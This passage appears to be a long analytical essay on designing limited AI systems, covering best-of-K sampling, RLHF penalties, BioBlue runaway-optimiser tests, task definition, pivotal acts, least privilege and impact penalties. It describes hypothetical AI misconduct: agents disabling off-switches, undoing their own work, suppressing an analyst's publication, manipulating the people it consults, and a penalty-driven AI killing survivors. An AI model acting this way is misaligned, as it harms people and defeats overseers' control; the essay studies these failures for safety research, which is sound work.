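Developers already use a rough relative of the quantilizer called "best-of-K" sampling, in which a language model produces K responses and a scoring model picks the best. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes this method as simple and effective. Any given response is at most K times as likely as it would be from the language model alone, so best-of-100 can raise expected harm by at most a factor of 100, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The language model takes the place of the trusted distribution, so the bound helps only if the model's ordinary responses are safe.

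Training can include a similar restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to score well on a measure of human preferences, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Runs with an adequate penalty stayed stable, while methods without a reference model could drift and over-optimise. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even very tight limits on the size of each update didn't prevent this. Small updates can add up to a large change if nothing keeps the model near its starting point. But the penalty is a looser restraint than a quantilizer's, because it limits the average departure from the reference model, not how much more likely each action can become.

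*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* also applies satisficing, with a method called SITAlign. While a model is writing a response, SITAlign maximises one goal, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of responses harmless once their harmlessness score passed a certain level, which suggests that pushing the score higher brings little benefit. SITAlign beat an earlier method by 22.3 percentage points on helpfulness, again with GPT-4 as the judge, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. This is evidence that thresholds can work in practice, but SITAlign still maximises its main goal, and a limited AI needs a threshold on that goal too.

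*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise its main goal less strongly would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. It favours limiting how far ahead training encourages an agent to plan, and cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented language-model agents from cheating through multi-step plans. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to accept some loss of performance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In their model, limiting capability to the right degree prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

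All of this assumes that designers can get the intended goal into the AI. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training a model on an objective doesn't ensure that the model will optimise it. Dave could therefore reward DAI throughout training for stopping at the right point and still get a system that behaves differently later.

### Do language models run away with a bounded goal?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity within bounds. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test ten times per model, for 100 steps a run. In the simplest test, the model had to keep one number near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step the model chose how much to add, if anything. Both models mostly succeeded.

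When given two independent numbers to manage, both models sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding steadily larger amounts to the second number, going from 15, 20 and 25 up to 325 with brief interruptions. That number finished 10,978 above its target of 100, while the first stayed within a few points of its own target. Other runs went wrong much later, including one in which the model behaved sensibly for 41 steps first.

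These models were not behaving like the broomstick, which pours more water because that raises its expected score. By the formula in *BioBlue*, GPT-4o mini earned about 325 points for its largest addition and lost roughly 110,000 for being so far above the target, and it had access to both figures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to continue patterns in the model's own recent actions and a default towards maximising. The regular steps of five fit the first explanation well. If it is right, a better utility function might not help, because the model isn't following the one it was given.

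Another test had no upper target but gave diminishing rewards for each of two resources, so the best strategy was to keep them balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its whole allowance into the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. An explicit reminder to balance the two improved performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose showed that such failures happen, but they looked for patterns by hand and reported no overall failure rates. Today's leading models are also far more capable than the two they tested. The contrast between one number and two still matters for Dave, whose AI would have several tasks at once, because a model that stops when it should on one task may fail to do so when another needs attention.

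In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum account of the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue for goals modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature within a healthy range. Under such a goal, too much is as bad as too little, so the AI has no incentive to overfill a cauldron. It still has an incentive to keep checking the water level. Keeping something within a range is also a continuing job, so a homeostatic goal limits how much the AI should produce but doesn't give it a point at which to finish.

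Newer models seem better at holding to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund and then pressured to pursue something else. Most of the recent models kept to the original goal, but they often continued the drift when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, which fits the pattern-copying explanation. Because the assigned goal was itself to maximise something, the experiment doesn't show whether these agents would have stopped once they had achieved enough.

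If an AI's own history can lead it astray, Dave has a practical reason to give DAI short tasks and clear its record between them. The drawback is that DAI could also have used the record to learn from its mistakes.

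## Defining the terms of a task, and the value judgements this requires

An AI with a bounded goal can still do the wrong thing if the terms of its task are badly defined. For example, DAI might shut down a hospital's diagnostic system because the system fits the definition of a competing AI project, then stop and wait for its next order.

Dave can leave "competing AI project" vague in conversation, but DAI has to decide whether each project counts, because it either shuts the project down or doesn't. Writing the definition out lets people inspect it, but definitional risk remains because even a clear definition can be wrong. For example, "any site with more than four graphics chips" is clear, but it would wrongly include most animation studios.

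### What a definition has to settle

For a task to be well defined, its designers must settle what counts as done, what counts as a violation along the way, and who decides unclear cases. *Task identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats identifying which outcomes fulfil a task as mainly a problem of communication. This may be harder with designs where users can't explain the task in words and have to supply labelled examples instead. An AI that has learned "strawberry" from labelled photographs might accept a plastic one.

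According to Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, users who want a safe plan have to convey what counts as completing the task, as well as their preferences about side effects and how the AI does the task. They also need some way of knowing that the plan it has found is safe.

The essay *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* gives everyday examples of both kinds of failure. Someone asks an AI to deal with spam calls, and it has their phone number changed. The calls stop, but this isn't what the person meant. Someone else asks for a flight, and the AI books the right one by hacking the airline. A single task can also fail in both ways.

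The damage a faulty definition does depends on how its errors are spread. Suppose an AI scores every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. If each score is within 5 points of the plan's true value, the chosen plan can be at most 10 points worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by 5 and underrate the best by 5. But if the scores are exactly right for 95 plans out of 100, and the other five are disasters that the definition wrongly ranks at the top, the AI will pick a disaster every time. Either definition could be described as 95 percent accurate, so designers who test one on typical cases can easily miss the errors that matter most.

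### Five candidate tasks

The tasks below run roughly from easiest to hardest to define in a way that people with different goals for the future could all accept.

| Task | Terms to define | What the definition settles about the eventual target |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate a strawberry at the cellular level and do nothing else | "Duplicate", "nothing else" | Very little, apart from which side effects matter |
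| Upload a design team and keep it "sane" | "Faithful upload", "sane" | Which changes of mind the team may undergo, and so which targets it could come to favour |
| Stop "unauthorised" or "bad" AI projects | "AI project", "authorised", "bad" | Who may build a Sovereign AI, or which goals it may have |
| Prevent designers from missing "the target they aim at" | "They", "target", "missing" | Whose intentions count, and which reading of an ambiguous target prevails |
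| Defer to "the electorate" | Who votes, on what question, by what rule | Whose values count, and how to resolve disagreements |

In Yudkowsky's strawberry task, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules. This would take technology far beyond ours, but a laboratory could check the result without any theory of the good life. The task shows that a job can require advanced capabilities without requiring similarly advanced knowledge of human values.

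The hard part of defining a narrow task is specifying that the AI should "do nothing else". No AI can follow this literally, because any machine gives off heat and moves air. The designers mean that the AI should have no *undesirable* side effects, but some alignment researchers object that this phrase hides most of the complexity of human values. They think extrapolating what people want could even be easier, since "what this agent is trying to achieve" may have a short mathematical definition and "no undesirable side effects" may not.

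Yudkowsky accepts that it would be simple to copy the goal of an agent whose goal was already known. But humans have no goal that an AI can just read, so it would have to work out what they want, including in situations far outside its data, where the people checking its answers could be fooled. This seems the stronger argument for a first system. A list of forbidden side effects could be much longer than necessary and still let an AI make a strawberry, whereas an AI that runs the future can't avoid every doubtful case.

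If the task is to upload a design team, its definition must refer to human minds. Arbital treats how to tell an AI that a simulated brain must be accurate enough not to be psychotic as a separate research problem. The problem continues after the upload. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg imagines augmented humans who develop a strong aversion to technical plans that lack robustness. They come to see such plans as bad in themselves, even when failure would be harmless and trial and error would be fun.

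An AI told to keep the team sane has to decide whether this change is a symptom or growth. If the AI treats it as a symptom, it removes a value from the people who will choose the target; otherwise, that value may shape their choice. Psychiatrists can't decide which it is, because they have no experience of minds like these. People outside might not notice a mistake in time. If the team runs at 10,000 times normal speed, about 27 years pass inside between an overseer's daily checks.

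### The dilemma over "bad" AI projects

An AI ordered to stop all bad AI projects needs a definition of "bad", and writing that definition involves many decisions about the eventual alignment target. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Chi and Cederborg treat this as one half of a dilemma. The other half is that an AI without such a definition can't stop bad projects reliably, and the decisions stay with people, who can make mistakes.

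Suppose a project plans to implement the parliamentary version of CEV, and nobody has noticed that its fallback is dangerous. An AI without a standard that rules out this target will let the project go ahead. An AI that stops the project for the right reason must have such a standard, which will also rule out other targets, perhaps including some that people would have chosen after careful thought.

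If "unauthorised" replaces "bad", the AI needs only a list of approved projects. This is the side of the dilemma where people decide and may be wrong. If whoever keeps the list approves the flawed parliament, the AI will protect it from interference. The designers also have to choose who keeps the list, and that choice may matter as much as any judgement about goals.

Another possibility is to forbid all large projects, whatever their goals. An AI could disable every computing cluster with more than four graphics chips without forming an opinion about CEV. But a developer could link a thousand sites of four chips each, and the AI would have to decide whether they formed one cluster. If it decided based on what the developer was trying to do, it would be judging goals, which the ban was meant to avoid. Someone would also need to be able to lift the ban. Otherwise the ban would settle the choice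 of target by ruling out every Sovereign AI forever.

The dilemma is real, but it is partly a matter of degree. Chi and Cederborg also describe it that way, as balancing the extra time an AI provides against the risk of lock-in. A chip limit and a ban on "projects that would harm humanity" both contain assumptions, but the chip limit contains far fewer, and people who disagree about nearly everything else could check whether the AI was applying it correctly. However, the chip limit will allow some dangerous projects and block some harmless ones.

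### Definitions that concern the choice itself

DAI also has to prevent designers from missing their target, which requires it to identify the target. Suppose a team writes down the rules of the parliament because it wants a fair compromise between everyone alive, and DAI finds that the rules would let a few cruel people dictate terms to everybody else. The team is about to miss its target if the target is the fair compromise, but not if it is the written rules.

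Dave has to choose between these readings before he launches DAI. On the literal reading, DAI helps cause a catastrophe that the team would have rejected. On the generous reading, DAI has to decide what a fair compromise is, and so gives a new target to a team that wanted help with engineering. Dave's rule of silence seems to require the literal reading, since correcting the rules would amount to ATA.

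The word "they" needs a definition as well. Engineers, managers and the government that pays for a project may describe its target differently, and a system that serves "the designers" has to choose whose description to follow.

It's easy to write down *some* definition of an electorate. Legislatures do it all the time. But a definition that is merely clear can decide which target wins. Suppose 100 voters rank three targets:

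- 40 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 35 prefer C to B and B to A.
- 25 prefer B to C and C to A.

If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with 40. If the top two go to a runoff, B drops out, its supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each rival head to head, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. The voters' preferences are the same in all three counts, so whether an AI that defers to the electorate ends up with A, B or C depends on a rule that somebody wrote before the vote.

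People who don't yet know which target each voting rule would favour may still be able to agree on one as fair, much as they do with ordinary constitutions. But a country can amend its election law after a bad result, and an electorate that has launched a Sovereign AI may not have that chance. Dave also has to decide whether the electorate includes children, people not yet born, and augmented or uploaded humans, and he can't put that question to the electorate without first deciding who is in it.

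### Yudkowsky and Christiano on how much a limited AI must know

Restricting an AI to tasks has little point if every useful task requires a full understanding of human values. This was the underlying issue in Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument in the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, where Christiano doubted that waiting for human instructions adds much safety.

Christiano's case rests on a construction he calls a pseudo-genie:

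1. Start with a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults people.
2. Each time it would consult a human, let the new system do so only with a small probability.
3. The rest of the time, have the system predict the human's answer and act as if it had received it.

He then claims that the pseudo-genie causes a catastrophe only if it predicts inaccurately or the original genie would have caused one anyway. He also makes the stronger claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, a prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause a catastrophe that the original would have avoided. He argues that a system doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to predict that its user won't give instructions that lead to the user's own death. He expects most other mispredictions to cause ordinary, temporary mistakes. He sets aside one exception, in which the AI comes to believe that it is in a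 simulation whose human is about to be replaced by something hostile.

The pseudo-genie avoids most of the waiting that Christiano objects to. He thinks the human effort a genie requires could grow exponentially, because the people instructing it will need advice from other AIs, and those AIs will also need human decisions.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts the weaker claim but expects the predictions to fail where they matter. He imagines ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts that the human will say "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The mistake looks absurd to the human, but the AI reasoned well from its evidence. The barrels stand for questions, including some questions of value, where a person's past judgements don't determine the next one.

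He also worries that small errors could add up. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in each round of instructions that a human will raise a vital objection. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict no objection every time, and will be right in 99 rounds out of 100. But if the rounds are independent, a real human would have about a 63 percent chance of raising the objection at least once in 100 rounds, and the system would miss it.

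Yudkowsky's alternative is an AI that avoids unnecessary effects and reports the large ones. It could, for example, make a burrito even if it couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

The exchange predates today's language models, which predict everyday human judgements well enough to support Christiano's side of the argument about burritos. They help less with the choice of an alignment target, because there is no record of past decisions to learn from. Even if Christiano is right about ordinary tasks, Dave has another reason to side with Yudkowsky here. If DAI predicted the electorate's vote instead of holding one, it would be extrapolating what humanity wants and acting on the result. That is close to CEV, the kind of target the electorate is supposed to be evaluating.

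### Asking questions, drawing narrow boundaries and borrowing roles

An AI that is unsure what a term covers can ask its users but, as Arbital notes, it must first recognise that the situation is ambiguous. An AI with a precise but wrong definition of "competing AI project" will see no ambiguity to ask about, so asking users helps more when a definition is vague than when it is precise but wrong.

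The designers also have to decide which questions are important enough to put to a human. Suppose DAI inspects a million computing sites a day and finds 1 percent of them unclear. At ten minutes a case, answering them all would take about 200 people working eight-hour days. These people would disagree with one another, so DAI would need a further rule about whose answer counts.

The AI may also manipulate the people it asks. If designers reward an AI for explaining things well, and measure this by users' reactions, the AI has a reason to search for whatever explanation gets the best reaction. Even an honest question can influence people. Suppose DAI asks the team with the parliament, "What should each delegate expect to happen if the talks fail?" It needs the answer to implement the target, but the question also draws the team's attention to the flaw. DAI must either ask, and so break its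 silence on ATA, or guess what the team meant. Asking therefore lowers definitional risk but increases interference.

Another partial remedy is to define concepts conservatively. Given some examples of burritos, an ordinary classifier tries to sort all possible objects into burritos and non-burritos. A conservative one looks for a fairly simple boundary that includes the examples and as little else as possible. It will reject many good burritos, but this hardly matters to an AI that only has to make one. Its burrito will closely resemble the examples, so it is less likely to be a strange object that technically qualifies.

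A narrow concept works well when the AI has to produce something and badly when it has to find every instance of something. If DAI learns a narrow concept of "competing AI project" from examples of large data centres, it will overlook a project spread across a million home computers. A broad concept would catch that project along with many harmless ones. A narrow concept of "sane" could do more harm than good, because an AI that accepted only patterns of thought close to known examples of sanity might suppress the unfamiliar ideas that a team needs to find a hidden flaw in a target.

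*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, suggests a different source of definitions. It argues that an AI should be aligned with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with human preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

DAI's closest human equivalent may be a returning officer, the official who runs an election. A returning officer can do the job well without knowing which candidate would govern best, and even if the voters choose badly. Returning officers are expected to treat candidates alike, keep quiet about their merits and send disputes to a court. If Dave borrowed these norms, he might not have to define a good outcome, and he would also know who should decide unclear cases.

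Returning officers, though, rely on election law and on courts that can overrule them. No such body of norms exists for an AI that polices every other AI project in the world, so somebody would have to write most of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected parties to agree on the norms, but DAI would affect everybody, which again raises the question of how "everybody" reaches a decision.

### Can a definable task be important enough?

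Copying a strawberry wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile AI. Dave needs a task that is definable and also powerful enough to stop every rival. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning things an AI could do that are too modest to be dangerous but would still prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later. He says that preventing this takes a great deal of power, and that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". If a weak system could do it, he reasons, people could probably do it already without AI.

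This argument is about power and leaves open whether a pivotal act could be clearly defined. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning all GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train AI. It shows how drastic an adequate plan would have to be, though he doesn't present it as the best one. People could tell fairly easily whether the task was done by counting the surviving chips, but it is much less clear what would violate its terms. The AI would have to act in homes, hospitals and military bases all over the world, and in each it would need to know what it may damage, whom it may deceive and what to do if somebody stands in the way. A strawberry can be made in one sealed room, so a designer can write a much shorter list of things to avoid.

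The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the plan's reliance on a single actor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he accepts that humanity may need to make a large change of course, and that no weak act will bring it about, but argues that many institutions should make the change together. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it.

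Critch thinks a gradual process would be safer, partly because of how others would react to the alternative. A laboratory that plans to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals, who then hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own. It also has to hire people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive has to worry that one of them will leave with a copy of the AI. A gradual process doesn't change the whole world at once. Critch claims only that it is more practical and less dangerous to attempt, not that it will succeed.

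Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounds less frightening mainly because Critch describes it vaguely. He asked what "way more secure" means, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers, an intelligence agency such as the NSA, or researchers testing security. A false alarm would mean firing a weapon at somebody's computers, possibly in another country.

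A many-party process still needs definitions. If ten countries each define "rogue AI", a bad definition does damage in one place, and the other nine can see the result before they copy it. But a developer can move to whichever country has the loosest definition. With DAI, a project can't avoid the definition by moving, but a mistake applies everywhere at once and possibly for good.

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, once planned to end the immediate danger with a limited AI. It now puts most of its hope in an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. Such an agreement would need many of the same definitions as DAI, including a limit on computing power and a rule for who can lift it. But inspectors and courts would apply them, and governments could amend a clause that turned out to be wrong. Because no powerful AI would enforce the ban, people wouldn't have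 to specify everything such an AI mustn't do. The difficulty would instead be political, because the halt fails if an important country stays out.

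## Doing no more than the task requires: minimality and side effects

An AI that stops rival projects worldwide could do a lot of damage in the process, even if it has a perfect definition of a rival project. Dave tries to prevent this by letting DAI do only what is absolutely necessary for its tasks. Computer security has had a rule like this for half a century, and alignment researchers have been trying to express the idea mathematically for about ten years.

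### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the access that their job requires. A program that prints payslips, for example, needs to read the salary file but not change it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes a time limit in the principle, so a program that needs extra rights for one action should lose them as soon as the action is complete.

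In practice, organisations grant far more access than anyone uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more access than they needed.

General-purpose AI makes the principle harder to apply. An administrator can work out what a payslip program needs because it only does one thing. A language model can behave like almost any program, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, so nobody can write a short list of its permissions in advance. Choosing the right tools isn't enough, because an agent that may send email can still send it to the wrong person. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), designers also have to limit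 when an agent uses a tool, what or whom it acts on, how much data it gets back and how much authority it passes to its helpers.

Least privilege alone would do little to restrain DAI, because it must be able to reach computers everywhere to shut down a rival anywhere. Dave therefore also has to shape what DAI chooses to do with its access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) makes the same distinction between having access and choosing how to use it for today's agents, which may have permission to use a powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough.

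### What "necessary" leaves open

Whether a step is necessary depends on how reliably the task has to succeed. Suppose DAI can look for rivals in three ways. Inspecting large data centres finds 96 percent of rivals, tracking chip sales finds three quarters of those the inspections miss, and reading AI researchers' private messages finds nine tenths of the rest.

| What DAI does | Share of rivals found |
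|---|---|
| Inspects large data centres | 96% |
| Also tracks chip sales | 99% |
| Also reads researchers' private messages | 99.9% |

If Dave asks for 95 percent, the inspections are enough and his rule forbids the other two steps. If he asks for 99.9 percent, all three steps are necessary, and the same rule lets DAI read the messages, including those in which researchers discuss alignment targets. Splitting DAI's job into yearly orders seemed a good way to give it an end, but it required a success rate of about 99.74 percent for each order. If one rival appears each year, that rate also makes reading the messages necessary.

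Taken literally, "necessary" can rule out too much. If DAI could disable a data centre either by cutting its power or by corrupting its software, neither step is necessary, since the other would do. A more sensible rule would allow any plan from which DAI can't remove a step without failing. But some terrible plans pass this test, such as "Destroy the electricity grid", which has only one step that DAI can't remove. To reject that plan, DAI needs a way to compare plans that would all work.

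Arbital's *Minimality principle* says that the first powerful AI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AIs from destroying the world six months afterwards. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky. For instance, searching for strategies across every field of knowledge might be more dangerous than searching within one field. Designers could confine routine work to narrow searches, make the AI ask permission for a wider one, and have people check the results before it continues.

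This could change which plan Dave prefers. To persuade every government to ban rival projects, DAI would have to predict in detail how politicians and voters think, and it could use the same knowledge to steer their choice of an alignment target. Disabling chips by force is mostly an engineering problem, but it looks more violent, so Dave would choose persuasion if he counted only risky-looking actions.

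Dangerous thinking has no unit of measurement. A designer can count an AI's wide searches but can't easily say how many of them are as bad as one burnt-out data centre.

### Putting a price on side effects

Impact measures compare plans by their effects on the world. Designers penalize the AI for changing things, so they don't have to list every change they would object to. A quantilizer, by contrast, makes drastic plans unlikely but doesn't measure how much they would disturb. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review research on impact measures, which they describe as dealing with the "do nothing else" part of an instruction. They find low impact hard to define formally.

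Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put a ceiling on *u*, and make it fairly easy to get close to, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even more enormous success.

To measure *R*, they compare a world in which the AI starts with one in which it never does. They imagine that the start signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so that both worlds are possible. Let X mean that the signal arrives and ¬X that it doesn't. The two worlds will always differ in where countless atoms are, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world *w* only by a list of values, *V*(*w*). The list might cover billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of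 the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One possible penalty is

R = max |P(*V*(*w*) | X) − P(*V*(*w*) | ¬X)|,

with the maximum taken over all worlds *w*. This is the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any one description. The quantities don't have to matter in themselves. An AI that took over the world would disturb a great many of them, and it would struggle to keep billions of readings normal while doing so.

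The penalty is meant to cover only changes that the AI could predict. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Partly because of this, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. They don't want this to count as a high impact, since almost anything could have changed such a close result. This exemption is reasonable for an AI that serves breakfast, but Dave wants to protect a vote. If a referendum on an alignment target were that close, DAI could decide it by accident without incurring a penalty.

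μ is also hard to set. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing, and the next one might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure impact by the options an agent destroys. Their agent receives its task reward minus β times the distance between the current state and a baseline state. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase rather than break it, because the detour reduces its task reward only slightly, but it will still break eggs when asked for an omelette.

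For the distance, let reach(*x*, *s*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Relative reachability is then

d = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states. In words, it is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't cancel out losses.

Suppose a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements. If we ignore how long it takes to move around, breaking one vase makes half of the arrangements permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves only one arrangement, and the penalty is about 0.999. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

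Relative reachability is therefore an improvement, but the penalty in this example isn't proportional to the damage. Breaking the second vase adds 0.25 to the penalty, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about reaching. This might help, but the designers would have to find out what those states are. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

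Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. For each extra goal *i*, the agent learns Qᵢ(*s*, *a*), the amount of that goal it could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

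Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Here R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale is usually the total of all the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅). Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could achieve 10 units of each after doing nothing. An action that reduces one to 6 and raises the other to 13 has a penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.35. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.23.

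The extra goals can be random because destructive actions tend to interfere with many goals, probably including the ones the designers forgot to mention. Breaking a machine, for example, hinders anyone who wants to make something with it. In the gridworld with the crate, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In the off-switch test, versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version, which also looked several steps ahead, left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making changes people want.

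### Choosing what to compare the world with

A poorly chosen baseline can make an impact penalty cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. An obvious baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish one square closer to a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish.

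An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. When the researchers added a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, measured against the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent lost fewer options by keeping the customer from eating it.

The same incentive would apply to DAI, although Krakovna and colleagues don't discuss politics. Suppose 60 percent of voters favour a target when Dave launches DAI, and an analyst is about to publish a flaw in the target that will reduce support to 20 percent. If DAI's penalty covers changes in public opinion, DAI can keep the penalty low by stopping publication, even if it has no preference for the target. Voters who have understood a flaw also can't easily unlearn it, so a penalty for irreversible change would count successful analysis as damage and give DAI a reason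 to keep the debate as it was at launch.

The penalty can avoid this problem by comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi and the analyst would have published anyway, so neither event adds to the penalty. But this inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is safe. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

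Offsetting could lead DAI to cause human extinction. In Cederborg's scenario, another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone if Dave hadn't launched DAI, so nearly everyone is dead in the inaction world. None of these researchers applies an impact measure to DAI, but a crude one shows the problem. Suppose the penalty is the number of people whose fate differs from the baseline. If DAI stops the rival and harms nobody, about 8 billion people are alive who would otherwise be dead. If it stops the rival but kills a billion people, the difference is only 7 billion, so the deadlier plan gets the lower penalty. Once DAI had its reward, it could bring the penalty down to zero by killing the survivors.

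Giving DAI short tasks makes this worse. If Dave orders it to stop rivals for one year, its reward depends only on that year. Afterwards only the penalty guides it, and the penalty favours a world without people.

Dave might try penalising only lost options, as relative reachability does. DAI would then incur no penalty for saving people, because their survival adds options. But almost any outcome leaves more options open than extinction does, so DAI would also incur almost no penalty for the damage it caused while saving them.

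Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which people want an AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI won't do it, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They suggest using two AIs. Alice calculates one coordinate of the laser's aim and Bob the other, and each assumes that the other is switched off. One coordinate is useless alone, so each AI can give the right answer and still count itself as having little impact. This stops working if the AIs can move around and notice each other. DAI has to search the whole world for other AIs, so Dave would find it hard to keep two halves of it unaware of each other.

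The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworlds. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking everything the agent has already done as given. To catch delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would follow in each case if it then did nothing more. The agent is penalised at most once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward, and from then on the safe vase is part of the baseline. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led to the desired behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third where the agent had to push a box without trapping it in a corner.

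Stepwise inaction would remove DAI's incentive to kill the people it had saved, but it wouldn't penalise DAI for causing harm that would also have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. DAI would be in the same position for as long as rivals were waiting for a chance to launch. If doing nothing today would let one of them kill everyone, the measure wouldn't penalise DAI for killing people who would have died anyway.

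For the car, a better baseline would be to keep following the road. The equivalent for DAI is a world where no rival launches and DAI does nothing else. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining such a baseline by considering only worlds in which the job gets done. If an AI gives stock tips that make its users rich, it compares the result with worlds where it was off and the users got rich through random tips. Armstrong and Levinstein want such luck not to be too rare.

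In Cederborg's scenario, people would almost certainly have died without DAI, so worlds where they survive without it would be very rare and might be strange. Perhaps humanity survives in most of them because a war destroyed the chip factories. DAI would then have a reason to make the real world look as if it had been through a war. Dave could instead describe the baseline world himself, but he would have to decide who governs it and what its people know about alignment targets.

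### From gridworlds to SafeLife

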